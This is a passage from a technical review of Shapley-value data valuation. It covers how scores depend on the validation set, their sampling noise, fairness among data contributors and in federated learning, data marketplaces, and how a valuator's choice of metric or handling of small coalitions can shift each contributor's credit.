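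Tian and colleagues based their explanation of the failures on this point. On one dataset, they found that a training example almost always either helps or hurts with a given validation example, whatever other data is present. The typical training example broke this pattern in about 0.025% of the cases they sampled. So for a single validation example, the sum of a subset's Shapley values is a good guide to whether the model will be right. Averaging over the validation set hides which validation examples each training example helps with. They found two training examples that had the same overall value, 0.0036, but helped with largely different validation examples, as their values on the separate validation examples had a correlation of only 0.18.

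One remedy, called NASH, keeps a training example's values for each validation example separate instead of averaging them. It picks training examples one at a time and gives the most credit for helping with validation examples that the data chosen so far helps little. This adds little computation, because the valuator already scores each validation example to compute the average.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, measure how redundancy weakens the ranking. Their guarantee applies when extra data never hurts and always has diminishing returns. Let c be the largest share of its stand-alone contribution that any example loses once all the others are present. The k highest-valued examples then score at least (1 − c)² times as much as the best possible k. If every example keeps at least 90% of its contribution,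 they score at least 81% as much. If even one example is completely redundant, c is 1 and the guaranteed score is zero. In a large training set, an example added last usually contributes almost nothing, so the guarantee is rarely useful in practice.

They also made the examples within each class gradually more alike. The average accuracy of models trained on the highest-valued data fell from 0.738 to 0.595, and data chosen by Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values did about as badly. Changing the examples may have affected the models in other ways, so redundancy may not explain the whole drop.

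### Comparisons with random selection

Wang and colleagues selected the highest-valued data from sets of 200 training examples and compared each selection with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. When the labels were clean, the selected data did slightly better or slightly worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best one. When they flipped many of the labels, the selected data matched or beat the best random subset.

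Wang and colleagues also propose a check to run before relying on the ranking. It fits a function of the weighted-sum form to the coalition scores collected while estimating the values, so it needs no extra models. Across 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, selection tended to be better when the fit was closer, and results varied widely when the fit was poor. They trust the check more for comparing versions of similar data than for comparing data from different fields.

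*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the broadest benchmark, compared eleven valuation methods with random scores on nine datasets. Data Shapley beat random scores at all four tasks, but no method was best at every task. Data-OOB was best at finding wrong labels. It rates an example by how well models trained without it predict its label. On a physics dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.53 for KNN-Shapley, the runner-up, and 0.29 for random scores.

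Jiang and colleagues also removed the highest-valued examples first and measured how fast accuracy fell. Data Shapley was among the best methods here, while Data-OOB often did worse than random. Evidently, a method that finds bad data well may not be good at finding the most helpful data. However, the training sets for this test had 20% flipped labels, a mixture that suits Data Shapley. The test also shows which examples reduce accuracy most when removed from the full set, whereas a buyer who wants a small set needs to know which examples work best together.

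More recent comparisons use data without planted errors. Chi and colleagues computed the best possible order for adding examples, which is feasible only for small sets because it requires the score of every subset. On eight datasets, the best existing method fell between 8% and 24% short of that order. Data Shapley was the best existing method on three of them, and random order was best on one. When they chose 500 examples from larger sets, random selection came second on three of the eight datasets, ahead of Data Shapley each time.

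Tian and colleagues also found that Data Shapley did not consistently beat random selection on natural data. It did well on two of their three main language tasks, which they attributed to uneven quality in the original data. Its advantage became clearer as they flipped more labels, up to 30%. NASH generally beat both Data Shapley and random selection.

One recent result is much more favourable. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), a buyer using noisy data tried to reach 69.6% validation accuracy within 100 rounds. Random selection needed nearly the whole dataset, while selection by estimated Shapley values needed as little as 10% of it.

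For language models, the comparisons mostly involve methods that estimate each example's influence with less computation. In *DATE-LM* (2025), all the methods beat random selection of pre-training data at their best settings, but a poor choice of one setting could make them worse than random. Chi and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions to further train a model with 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 62.8% with random selection, 62.9% with a strong existing method, and 63.9% with their own method.

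### Testing on the validation set

Not all of these comparisons test the chosen data on new examples. Ghorbani and Zou removed patients from the training data and measured the effect on people they had not used to compute the values, to avoid biasing the results in the method's favor. Jiang and colleagues used 100 validation examples to compute the values and, for most datasets, 3,000 separate test examples to measure accuracy. But Wang and colleagues tested their selections on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, because they say this fits their theory better. Tian and colleagues also report accuracy on validation data.

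When the same examples are used to choose a model and to test it, luck inflates its score. Suppose 1,000 models are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a validation set of 100 examples, the luckiest will probably score about 95%, but it will still be right only 85% of the time on new examples. Models trained on overlapping data make similar mistakes, so luck inflates their scores less.

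When Wang and colleagues compare Data Shapley with the average random subset, the bias favours Data Shapley, so their finding that it did no better on clean data is stronger than it looks. The bias is a bigger problem for NASH, because NASH picks training examples to improve predictions on particular validation examples, and one of its language tasks had only 277 validation examples. Some of NASH's lead might disappear on new data.

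A buyer can avoid the problem by setting aside a test set before computing any values and using it once, after choosing the data. If the result is disappointing and the buyer chooses again, the test set has influenced the selection, so the next check needs new examples.

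## How much do the scores change when the validation set changes?

Shapley values are additive, so when the score is an average over the validation examples, as accuracy is, a contributor's value is the average of its values on the individual examples. Choosing a validation set therefore means choosing how much weight each example gets. If a fifth of the validation patients are children, performance on children has a fifth of the weight in every contributor's value.

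### Changing the mix

In the three-hospital example, let s be the share of younger patients in the validation set. Suppose the starting accuracy of 60% is the same in both age groups. Records from A, B or both raise accuracy on younger patients by 20 points, and records from C raise accuracy on older patients by 30. A and B split the gain on younger patients, so each has a value of 10s. C has a value of 30(1 − s).

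| Share of younger patients | A | B | C | C's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 3 | 14% |

The ranking reverses at s = 0.75. When 90% of the validation patients are younger, A and B are each worth three times as much as C, and C's share of any revenue falls from three-fifths to one-seventh, although no hospital has changed its data.

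The valuator computes one set of values for each age group and reweights them to fill in this table, without training any more models. This works for accuracy and average error, but not for measures such as F1, which are ratios and can't be averaged over examples.

Even a small change in the validation set's class balance can affect the scores. In *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024) valued 200 training examples from census data, where the task is to predict whether someone's income is above $50,000. The training set had equal numbers from the two income classes. When the validation set had 105 examples from one class and 95 from the other, training examples from the class with 105 had higher values on average, and a more uneven ratio widened the gap.

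A difference of ten people can matter this much because a training example tends to help with its own class and hurt with the other, and its value is the small difference between the two effects. Suppose a typical example adds 1 point to accuracy on its own class and takes 0.8 points off the other. On a balanced validation set, its value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 points. With a 105:95 split, an example from the larger class is worth 0.145 points and one from the smaller class is worth 0.055.

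It isn't clear that the validation set should be balanced. Most people in the census data earn less than $50,000, so, as Jahagirdar and colleagues point out, a balanced set doesn't match the population.

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, chose balance. They valued 2,000 chest X-rays as training data for a model that detects pneumonia. Only 10% of the training images had a pneumonia label, but almost half of the 500 validation images did. All of the 100 highest-valued training images had a pneumonia label, and three radiologists who checked them judged 22 of those labels to be wrong. (Every one of the 22 showed some other abnormality, which may be why the images were still useful.)

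Tang and colleagues attribute the high values to the rarity of pneumonia in the training set. The mix of images in the validation set probably contributed too. Only about 1% of the X-rays in the full collection have a pneumonia label. On a validation set with that mix, a model that never diagnosed pneumonia would be right about 99% of the time, so the pneumonia images could add at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

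*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. One of its datasets records whether runs of a climate model succeeded or crashed, and 91.3% succeeded. The crashes had lower Shapley values, so removing low-valued data made the classes even less balanced. This is what we would expect from the weights if the validation set had about the same class mix as the rest of the data, which a random split usually gives. But the two studies also differ in data and models. A proper test would value one training set on both kinds of validation set.

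The ranking also depends on other choices. When Naggita and LaChance changed only how they filled in missing data entries, the rank correlation between two sets of Shapley values on one dataset was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports large shifts in rank when other settings of the utility function change.

### The luck of the draw

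Two validation sets with the same mix of people can give different scores because they contain different individuals. Jahagirdar and colleagues drew five validation sets of 200 examples each from the same pool of census data, and used each set to value the same 1,000 training examples, some of them mislabelled. Many training examples had a positive value under one set and a negative value under another. The ranking of the examples also changed, and mislabelled examples moved about as much as clean ones. Someone who deleted the lowest-valued examples would have deleted different ones depending on which validation set they used.

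Jahagirdar and colleagues attribute the reordering to the small differences between values, which simple arithmetic supports. If 1,000 training examples share a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy, their average value is 0.02 points. On a validation set of 1,000 examples, correcting one prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 points, as much as five average training examples do. With 200 validation examples, it raises accuracy as much as 25 do. Averaging over many coalitions produces values much finer than these steps, but the valuator scores every coalition on the same validation examples, so the average still depends on which examples they are.

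Suppose a training example has a true value of 0.02 points, and its value on individual validation examples varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points because it helps on some and hurts on others. With 200 validation examples, the typical error in its estimated value is 0.035 points, and the estimate has about a 29% chance of being negative. That chance falls to about 10% with 1,000 validation examples and is practically zero with 10,000.

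Ranking two training examples correctly is harder than getting the sign of one example's value right. Even with 10,000 validation examples, an example worth 0.02 points would rank above one worth 0.025 points about a quarter of the time, if the errors in the two values are independent.

Jahagirdar and colleagues also prove that the expected gap between a value computed on k random validation examples and the value computed on the whole population is at most a constant times 1/√k, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The bound is far too loose to be a guide to single training examples. With 200 validation examples, 1/√k is about 7 percentage points, several hundred times the average value of 0.02 points. Real errors are much smaller, because the two scores in a marginal contribution come from the same validation examples and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted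 from the other.

The Banzhaf value doesn't guarantee a stable order when the validation set changes, either. For a model that is right 85% of the time, accuracy measured on 200 validation examples has a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Wang and Jia's guarantee allows errors of up to half the difference between two training examples, so it covers only pairs that differ by more than 5 points. The Banzhaf ranking may be more stable in practice than their proof guarantees.

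Changing the validation set is much less of a problem for contributors who supply a lot of data. Suppose that hospital C's records only turn wrong predictions into right ones, and that the valuator draws 200 patients at random, on average half of them younger. C's value of 15 points would typically vary by about 2.5 points from one draw to the next, and A's value of 5 by about 1. C would almost always stay ahead, but the split of the money would still change, so a contract that pays by the percentage point would pay partly for luck.

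In the most reassuring test, Tang and colleagues valued their 2,000 X-rays again with a different validation set of 500 images, and they describe the new values as highly correlated with the old ones. This is compatible with the instability in the census experiment, because a strong correlation over 2,000 images can come mostly from the two ends of the ranking while the order in the middle changes a lot. The bottom of the original ranking was informative, since the radiologists judged 65 of the 100 lowest-valued images to be mislabelled, compared with 20 of 100 chosen at random.

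The second validation set, however, tested only the effect of random sampling. It came from the same collection of X-rays, and 49.0% of its images had a pneumonia label, compared with 49.8% in the first. It therefore gives no evidence about how the scores would change with images from another hospital or with a realistic share of pneumonia cases.

A valuator can estimate how much the scores depend on which examples happened to be in the validation set without collecting new data. It records which validation examples each model got right, draws random resamples of the validation set, and recomputes every value on each resample. The spread of the results gives a margin of error for each contributor. For 22,000 models and 1,000 validation examples, the record has 22 million right-or-wrong entries, which fit in less than 3 megabytes. Resampling can't show how the scores would change if the set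 included a kind of patient it lacks.

### How large a set is enough?

A larger validation set gives more useful values. Jahagirdar and colleagues mislabelled some of 1,000 training examples from credit card data, then searched for them with KNN-Shapley. They found more of the bad labels as they enlarged the validation set. This improvement is consistent with the 1/√k rule, but such a rule doesn't give a minimum size for the validation set.

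How many validation examples are enough depends heavily on the valuation method. *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that train no models and compute no Shapley values. One of them, LAVA, finds the way of matching the training set to the validation set that gives the smallest total distance, and scores each training example by its effect on that distance. KAIROS, the paper's own method, scores a training example mainly by whether it resembles the validation data more than it resembles the rest of the training data.

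In one experiment, a fifth of a set of film reviews was corrupted, and each method was judged by what share of its lowest-valued fifth was corrupted. Random scores would get 20%. LAVA needed 9,000 validation examples to reach 77%, while KAIROS needed 30 examples.

The comparison used one dataset, and the paper reporting it had proposed the winning method. Still, a 300-fold difference is large enough to show that a validation set size that suits one method can't be carried over to another. The size required for Data Shapley also depends on the purpose. It takes fewer validation examples to find a badly mislabelled example than to put two good ones in the right order, and fewer to divide payment among three hospitals than among 1,000 patients.

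Enlarging a validation set is often more expensive than enlarging a training set. Training labels can come from automatic tools and contain mistakes, but validation labels need to be reliable, which usually means paying experts. Zhu and colleagues gave this expense as their reason for testing small validation sets.

### Noisy validation data

The validation set can also change without gaining or losing examples, for instance if its owner blurs the records to protect people's privacy. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu simulated this by adding random noise to the features of the validation examples, without changing the labels or the training data, and then computing KNN-Shapley values. As the noise increased, the values moved towards zero. Their average fell, their spread narrowed, and fewer training examples had positive values.

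The scores change because noise changes which training examples are nearest, so a slight move in a validation example can shift credit to different neighbours. For example, in the earlier calculation with five training examples and K = 2, noise could make example 3 nearer than example 2.

| Training example | Right label? | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Yes | 5/12 | 1/4 |
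| 3 | No | −1/12 | −1/4 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1/2 |

Example 1 is still the nearest and still has the right label, but it loses two-fifths of its value. The total halves because one of the two nearest neighbours now has the wrong label.

Noise generally makes validation examples harder to classify, which lowers the full-data score. By the efficiency property, the values must add up to the gain in score from training on the full data, so a smaller gain makes some of the fall in the average value inevitable.

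Shen and his co-authors divide validation examples by whether their five nearest training examples have mixed labels, which means the validation example lies near the boundary between classes. Near the boundary, noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel, and the training examples' values shrink almost to zero. Away from the boundary, the neighbours mostly agree, so the prediction stays the same and the credit is spread among different training examples. In a test with only two validation examples, about 700 training examples lost their positive values when both validation examples were away from the boundary, compared with about 500 and 300 in the other two combinations.

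The effect on payment is less clear. If noise shrank every value by the same proportion, neither the ranking nor anyone's share of the money would change. The changes in average, spread and number of positive values don't show how many training examples changed rank. But a scheme that pays only for positive values would stop paying some people.

The proposed correction works in three steps:

1. For each training example, average its noisy values separately over the validation examples near the boundary and over the rest.
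2. Stretch each group of averages until its spread matches the spread of the values computed without noise, then combine the groups according to their share of the validation set.
3. Add the same constant to every result, chosen so that the share of positive values is also what it was without noise.

The experiments used made-up data and six real datasets: speech sounds, computer activity, newsgroup posts, credit card defaults, and two benchmark sets called Planes2D and Pol. In each, the corrected values had nearly the same spread and number of positive values as the clean ones.

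That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correction targets the clean spread and the clean share of positive values. Stretching and shifting also can't restore the original neighbours. Within each group, the training examples keep the order that the noise gave them.

The larger difficulty is that the targets come from values computed on the clean validation set. A valuator who has that set can use the clean values directly, so only a valuator limited to the blurred set would need the correction. That valuator would have to get the targets from someone else, who could also compute the clean values.

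## Who decides what goes into the validation set, and is that fair?

Each contributor's share depends on the mix of cases in the validation set, so contributors have a financial interest in who picks those cases. Data Shapley has no step for picking them. Whoever runs the valuation needs the set before starting the calculation, and the formula produces values whether or not the set is well chosen.

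Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, illustrate the problem with two private hospitals that pool their records to predict diabetes. One cares most about accurate predictions for women, the other about accurate predictions for young people. Any mix of validation patients the valuator chooses will favour somebody, and Sim and colleagues call getting everyone to agree on a common set "tedious or even impossible". Their scheme rewards each hospital with a trained model instead of money, and a hospital with more valuable data receives a better model. If a scheme like this valued data on a validation set, the choice of validation patients would affect how well each hospital could treat its own patients.

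A hospital in this position also has two interests that may conflict. As a supplier, it gets more credit if the validation patients resemble the patients in its records. As a user, it wants to reward data that helps with the patients it expects to see, and that data may belong to someone else. If the hospital that cares about young people has few records of them, a validation set full of young people would suit its doctors but lose it most of the credit.

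Even if the parties agree on a validation set, the agreement may not last. Sim and colleagues point out that the cases a party needs to predict are likely to change over time. In the three-hospital example, C's share fell from 60% to 33% when the proportion of younger patients in the validation set rose from half to three-quarters. A contract could require new validation patients every year, but someone would have to label them, and the hospitals would need a rule for the mix of younger and older patients.

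"Impossible" is probably too strong. The two hospitals are a made-up example, and companies settle harder questions by contract. The hospitals could agree on equal numbers of each kind of patient. Sim and colleagues concede in a footnote that validation accuracy would be the best measure if the parties did agree. They think this is unlikely, and propose measuring how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model instead.

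### Where the examples would come from

Contributors who agree on a mix of validation examples still have to find them. Expert labels cost money, and Ghorbani and Zou note that data resembling the data the model will be used on can also be expensive to gather. The cheapest source is the contributors' own records, but every record they hold back for validation is one fewer for training.

Privacy makes this harder. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers competing healthcare firms that won't share patient records with each other. Each firm sends the party valuing the data only a statistical summary, with random noise added to hide whether any particular patient is in the data. The summary is enough to fit the kinds of model the paper studies, but not to measure a model's accuracy, which requires individual labelled cases.

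Secure hardware could help, since it lets a valuator compute on records that nobody can read. But the published values would still carry information about those records. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes a basic tension between strong privacy guarantees, which limit how much one person's record can affect what gets published, and data valuation, which publishes how much each record matters. It also reports that the main machine-learning conferences have accepted few papers on the subject.

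The obstacle is greatest in federated learning, where many contributors (called clients) train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their model updates, never the data. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes schemes that link up to millions of phones from schemes that link up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks. To score clients in either kind, the server would need a dataset that covers all of their cases, which *CoAst* (2024) calls infeasible in real deployments. The server can use whatever data it has, but *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) warns that such a set may be biased relative to the clients' data. A hundred hospitals could each send some held-out cases, but that brings back the privacy problem.

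### What the four conditions promise

The argument that Data Shapley's division among contributors is fair rests on the four Shapley conditions. All four are conditions on the score V, and they hold for any V, no matter how the validation cases used to compute it were chosen.

Under the zero-value condition, a contributor whose data never changes the score gets nothing. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) gave each party 2,000 images of two randomly chosen handwritten digits. They valued the parties on a validation set containing only the digits 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, so parties with none of those digits got zero. A party that supplied only sevens and nines would be paid nothing, even if the model later had to read sevens.

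Symmetry requires equal values for contributors who add equally to the score. Suppose only hospitals A and C contribute data, without B. If 60% of the validation patients are younger, A and C each add 12 points to any coalition, so symmetry requires equal pay. If 50% are younger, A adds 10 points and C adds 15, so C must be paid more under strict desirability, the condition that a contributor who adds more must get more. The choice of validation set therefore determines whether the same two hospitals, with the same records, must get equal shares.

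Additivity allows the valuator to combine validation sets, but it doesn't determine how to weight them. Suppose one set has 900 younger patients and another has 100 older ones. Adding the numbers of correct predictions gives younger patients nine times the weight of older ones, while adding the two accuracy percentages gives both groups the same weight. Both methods satisfy additivity, but contributor C's share is 14% under the first and 60% under the second.

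Efficiency guarantees that the values add up to the whole gain in V. That gain excludes improvements on cases outside the validation set, so contributors get no credit for them. If the hospitals earn most of their revenue from older patients but the validation set is mostly younger ones, they will still pay out all the money, but largely to the wrong hospitals.

Adding more fairness conditions doesn't remove the dependence on the validation set. Sim and colleagues' scheme for model rewards also requires that a contributor whose data improves receive more, but data counts as improved only if it raises some coalition's score. If that score came from a validation set, a hospital that doubled its records on a kind of patient missing from the set would receive nothing extra.

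Ghorbani and Zou call it "reasonable and desirable" that the value of data depends on the task. They are right that data has no value apart from a use. Their position works well when someone with the authority to set the task has done so, such as a health service that will use the model on a known population. It works less well in a consortium whose members will use the model on different patients, because the members disagree about the task.

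### Contributors with rare data

Contributors with unusual data can lose the most from the choice of validation set. Suppose five contributors train a model to recognise ten kinds of image, which are equally common in the validation set. Four of them have images of the same nine kinds, and the fifth has images of only the tenth. Assume that a model always recognises a kind if someone in the coalition that trained it has images of that kind, and only then. The fifth contributor adds 10 percentage points of accuracy to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is 10. The other four share the remaining 90 points equally and get 22.5 each.

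The fifth contributor is the only one the group can't replace, so leave-one-out gives it 10 points and the others zero, which reverses the Shapley ranking. All five Shapley values would be equal if the tenth kind made up a fifth of the validation set. If it made up two-fifths, the fifth contributor would get 40 points and the others 15 each. Whether 10 points is a fair reward therefore depends on how much the tenth kind matters, which might be a lot if it is a rare cancer.

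In *Is Shapley Value fair?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied "Mavericks", clients in federated learning that hold data few or no other clients have. They simulated 50 clients, with five training in each round, and computed Shapley values for those five. In most tests a single Maverick held every example of one class, often more than half of all the data in its round. Its Shapley value was below average early in training and rose to about average later. The researchers call both results unfair, because by their definition a client's share of the credit should match its share of the data.

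That definition is easy to dispute, because one of the main reasons to use Data Shapley is that the number of examples is a poor measure of their worth. The practical harm they report is more convincing. A server that picks clients by Shapley value rarely picks the Maverick early on, when the model most needs the missing class.

The proposed remedy favours clients whose mix of classes is far from the mix across all clients. It also favours clients that resemble the data selected so far, and does so more strongly each round. The server therefore picks Mavericks more often early in training and less often later. To reach a set accuracy, this method needed 40 rounds on handwritten digits, where random selection needed 72, and 107 rounds on a set of colour photographs, where random selection needed 143. Picking the Maverick in every round lowered accuracy in the long run, because its data was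 worth a lot at first and less later. A single value per contributor does not show this change.

Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, changed the score instead. They compute a separate Shapley value for each class, using accuracy on that class, and then add up the values with more weight on the classes where the model does badly. The weight on a class is proportional to exp((1 − accuracy)/T), where the valuator chooses T. If the model is right on 90% of a common class and 50% of a rare one, the rare class counts about 1.5 times as much when T is 1, and 55 times as much when T is 0.1. The valuator who chooses T is therefore also deciding how much some people's cases count relative to others'.

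In one test of a client-selection method, two of the 50 clients were Mavericks, each the only holder of one class. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 82.9%, compared with 74.5% for the best of six other selection methods. A model that never learned the Mavericks' two digits could reach only about 80%. The lead was smaller on colour photographs, at 64.8% against 62.7%. The Mavericks also earned more than the other clients, whereas they earned less under plain Shapley values. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the method's weights favour any client whose classes are hard for the model. The method also needs a validation set on the server that includes the rare classes.

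Overall accuracy can also hide differences between single examples. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-Shapley*, found two training images with the same label that changed a model's overall accuracy by the same amount. One raised accuracy on its own class, while the other lowered it and made up the difference on the other class. They suspected that images of the second sort are often mislabelled, so they scored each example by

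(accuracy on its own class) × e^(accuracy on the other classes)

with both accuracies measured as shares of the whole validation set.

Suppose the accuracies for an example's own class and for the other classes are both 0.40. An example that adds 0.02 to the first and takes 0.01 from the second raises the score by 0.024. One that takes 0.01 from the first and adds 0.02 to the second lowers the score by 0.003, although both examples add 0.01 to overall accuracy. Schoch and colleagues tested the method with four classifiers on nine datasets, and in almost every case it beat earlier methods at finding wrong labels and ranking data for removal.

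They also prove that, up to constants, their formula is the only one of its general type with two properties they consider desirable. One is that accuracy on an example's own class takes priority. This makes sense for finding mislabelled data, but it would be an odd rule for payment, because a contributor whose records mainly help classify patients in other classes would lose credit.

### Scoring data by its effect on fairness

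The choice of validation set can be unfair to the people a model serves as well as to those who contribute its training data. Huang, Huang and Liu distinguish fairness among the organisations that train a model from the model's fairness to the people it serves. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024) address the second kind in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting*. Their method, FairShap, uses Shapley values to value each training example by its effect on a measure of fairness between groups.

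Equal opportunity is one measure of fairness. Among people who really belong in the favourable category, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, the model should identify the same share in each group. FairShap uses the KNN-Shapley formula to find how much each training example helps the model classify each case in a reference set, which serves as the validation set. It averages these effects separately for each group, then gives more weight in training to the examples that most reduce the gap between groups.

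Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver first tried it on photographs of faces, with a model that classifies people by sex. The training set was biased, and the smaller reference set was designed to be fair. The table shows how often the model was right on new faces from the fairer collection.

| Training data | All | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 77.2% | 63.5% | 89.6% | 26.1 |
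| Weighted by accuracy-based Shapley values | 79.3% | 74.2% | 83.9% | 9.7 |
| Weighted by FairShap | 79.9% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 3.1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary Shapley values computed on the fairer reference set, which cut the gap from 26 points to 10 without the fairness measure. FairShap, which includes that measure, cut it to 3. Results for men got worse with both methods.

The second test used census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and took the reference set from the same biased data. Weighting by the ordinary values did not narrow the equal-opportunity gap between the sexes, which was 0.451 without weights and 0.452 with them. FairShap reduced it to 0.002, while accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.0%. A much simpler method, which gives everyone of the same sex and income category the same weight, did just as well. The two tests used different data and models,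 but together they suggest that a fair reference set can do much to make a model fair, and that with a biased one the valuator has to build fairness into the score.

FairShap's scores are meant for training models and would be a strange basis for pay. In a set of German credit records, women with good credit got higher values than men with good credit, and men with bad credit got higher values than women with bad credit. If pay followed these scores, two people with identical finances would receive different amounts because of their sex. The formula for this kind of data also scores an example as highly for lowering the better-treated group's rate as for raising the other group's.

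### Letting the buyer choose

The problem of agreeing on a validation set disappears if one buyer pays for the model and supplies the validation data. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a logistics company that wants to forecast demand for its stock, and shops that sell records of how many people walk past or come in each minute. The company gives the marketplace its past demand figures and a bid, such as $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in the forecast. The marketplace trains a model on the shops' data, adding noise to it if the bid is below the current price. It then charges the company according to the improvement and divides the money among the shops by their contribution to that company's forecast.

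The buyer's cases are the ones that count, so nobody has to agree on whose to use. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that the marketplace could score the forecast on demand that hasn't happened yet, which would address Sim and colleagues' worry about cases that change over time. In *ZK-Value* (2026), the buyer likewise supplies a private validation set to represent its task.

This is the best reply to the agreement problem, but it applies only to sales and, as Agarwal and colleagues state, assumes that buyers report their real task. A shop's income depends on how much each buyer will pay for accuracy, so data about people whom no buyer wants to serve earns nothing. Few would object to this for forecasts of warehouse stock, but for medical records it would mean paying least for data on the patients whom the market already neglects.

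### Adding up several sets

When contributors also use the model, each can supply its own validation set. In Ohrimenko and colleagues' market, every party submits training data and a validation set. Each party pays for the improvement it gets on its own set and earns money when its data improves results on other parties' sets. The market builds each party a model that does well on its own set and badly on the others' tasks, so a party that misrepresents its needs gets a model that doesn't meet them.

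The parties no longer need to agree on examples, but they still need to agree on how much weight each party's validation set gets. Ohrimenko and colleagues add the parties' accuracies together and charge everyone the same price per point of accuracy, so a point on a small clinic's set counts as much as a point on a large hospital's. The parties could instead weight the sets by number of patients, which would favour the large hospital.

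Equal weights can also make the result depend on how the contributors are organised. If A, B and C each submit a set of their own patients, two-thirds of the total weight goes to younger patients, and C gets 43% of the money. If A and B merge and submit one set, younger patients get half the weight and C gets 60% of the money, although everyone's records and patients are the same.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) has each source split its data at random, for example in half, and uses each held-back part as the validation set for a separate game among all the sources. The paper also describes a variant that evaluates each source's data only on the other sources' validation sets. Symmetry then holds only in a modified form. Two sources that add equally to every coalition get equal rewards only if the first is worth as much on the second's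 validation set as the second is on the first's.

Such a rule would be very hard on Mavericks. Hospital C is the only one with older patients, so its records would help only on its own validation set. They add nothing on A's and B's sets, so C would get zero.

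## Can whoever runs the valuation steer the result?

Whoever runs the valuation can steer the result even when the contributors have agreed on a validation set and nobody changes it. The valuator still has to decide how to turn each model's predictions on that set into a number, and what number to give a coalition with too little data to train a sensible model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, point out that the machine-learning task leaves many such decisions open. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, they measure how much three of these decisions change the assigned credit, and show how a valuator could search for the settings that favour a chosen group.

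The valuator trains the final model on everyone's data in the same way whatever the three settings are, so nobody can detect the choice by examining the model. Honest valuators must choose settings too, and Diehl and Wilson argue that there is no principled way to justify one over another.

### Transforming the score

Suppose contributors A and B supply data for a model that forecasts a shop's daily sales. A common score for forecasts is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Many people use its square root instead, because that is in the same units as the sales.

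| Training data | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| A alone | 36 | 6 |
| B alone | 100 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

B's data doesn't reduce the error on its own, but once A has joined, it removes all the error that remains, which is 36 of the 100 points of squared error or 6 of the 10 points of its square root. B joins second in half the orders, so its Shapley value is half of that, or 18% of the total gain with squared error and 30% with the square root. If a $100,000 payment is split in proportion to Shapley value, B gets $12,000 more with the square root.

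Both measures rank the four models in the same order, so someone who only wanted the best model would pick the same one with either measure. Other measures that keep this order can move B's share further. B gets half of the gain that remains after A joins, and the valuator can make that remainder as large or as small as it likes by stretching the scale. B's share can therefore be anything between 0 and 50%.

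With three or more contributors, switching from squared error to its square root can also change the ranking. Suppose the squared error is 49 with X alone, 64 with Y alone, 16 with X and Z together, and 4 with Y and Z together. The gap between X's and Y's Shapley values is the average of the gap when each is alone and the gap when each is combined with Z. With squared error, X is 15 ahead alone and 12 behind with Z, so it ranks above Y by 1.5 points. With the square root, X is 1 ahead alone and 2 behind with Z, so it ranks below Y by half a point.

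One reply is that the right measure is the one that reflects the money gained or lost. If the shop's losses grow with the square of the error, 18% is the correct share for B. Diehl and Wilson accept that a score based on revenue and costs is promising, because it comes closest to the reward a coalition could earn on its own. But somebody has to estimate that reward for coalitions that never sold anything, and every uncertain estimate gives the valuator another choice.

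### Very small coalitions

Some coalitions have only one or two records, and many learning algorithms don't work on so little data. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a linear regression with 100 input variables, trained on 1,000 records. The usual method has no unique solution for coalitions of fewer than 100 records. The valuator could defend either switching to a variant that works with less data or treating so few records as useless and giving the coalition the same score as no data. The software that Jiang and colleagues released with their OpenDataVal benchmark ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

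In the three-hospital example, the valuator might argue that nobody would use a diagnostic model built on one hospital's records, and so score each hospital alone at 60%, the same as no data. The Shapley values then change from 5, 5 and 15 points to 5.8, 5.8 and 13.3, and C's share falls from 60% to 53%. If the valuator also scored every pair of hospitals at 60%, each hospital would get a third. The model trained on all three hospitals' records is right 85% of the time in every case.

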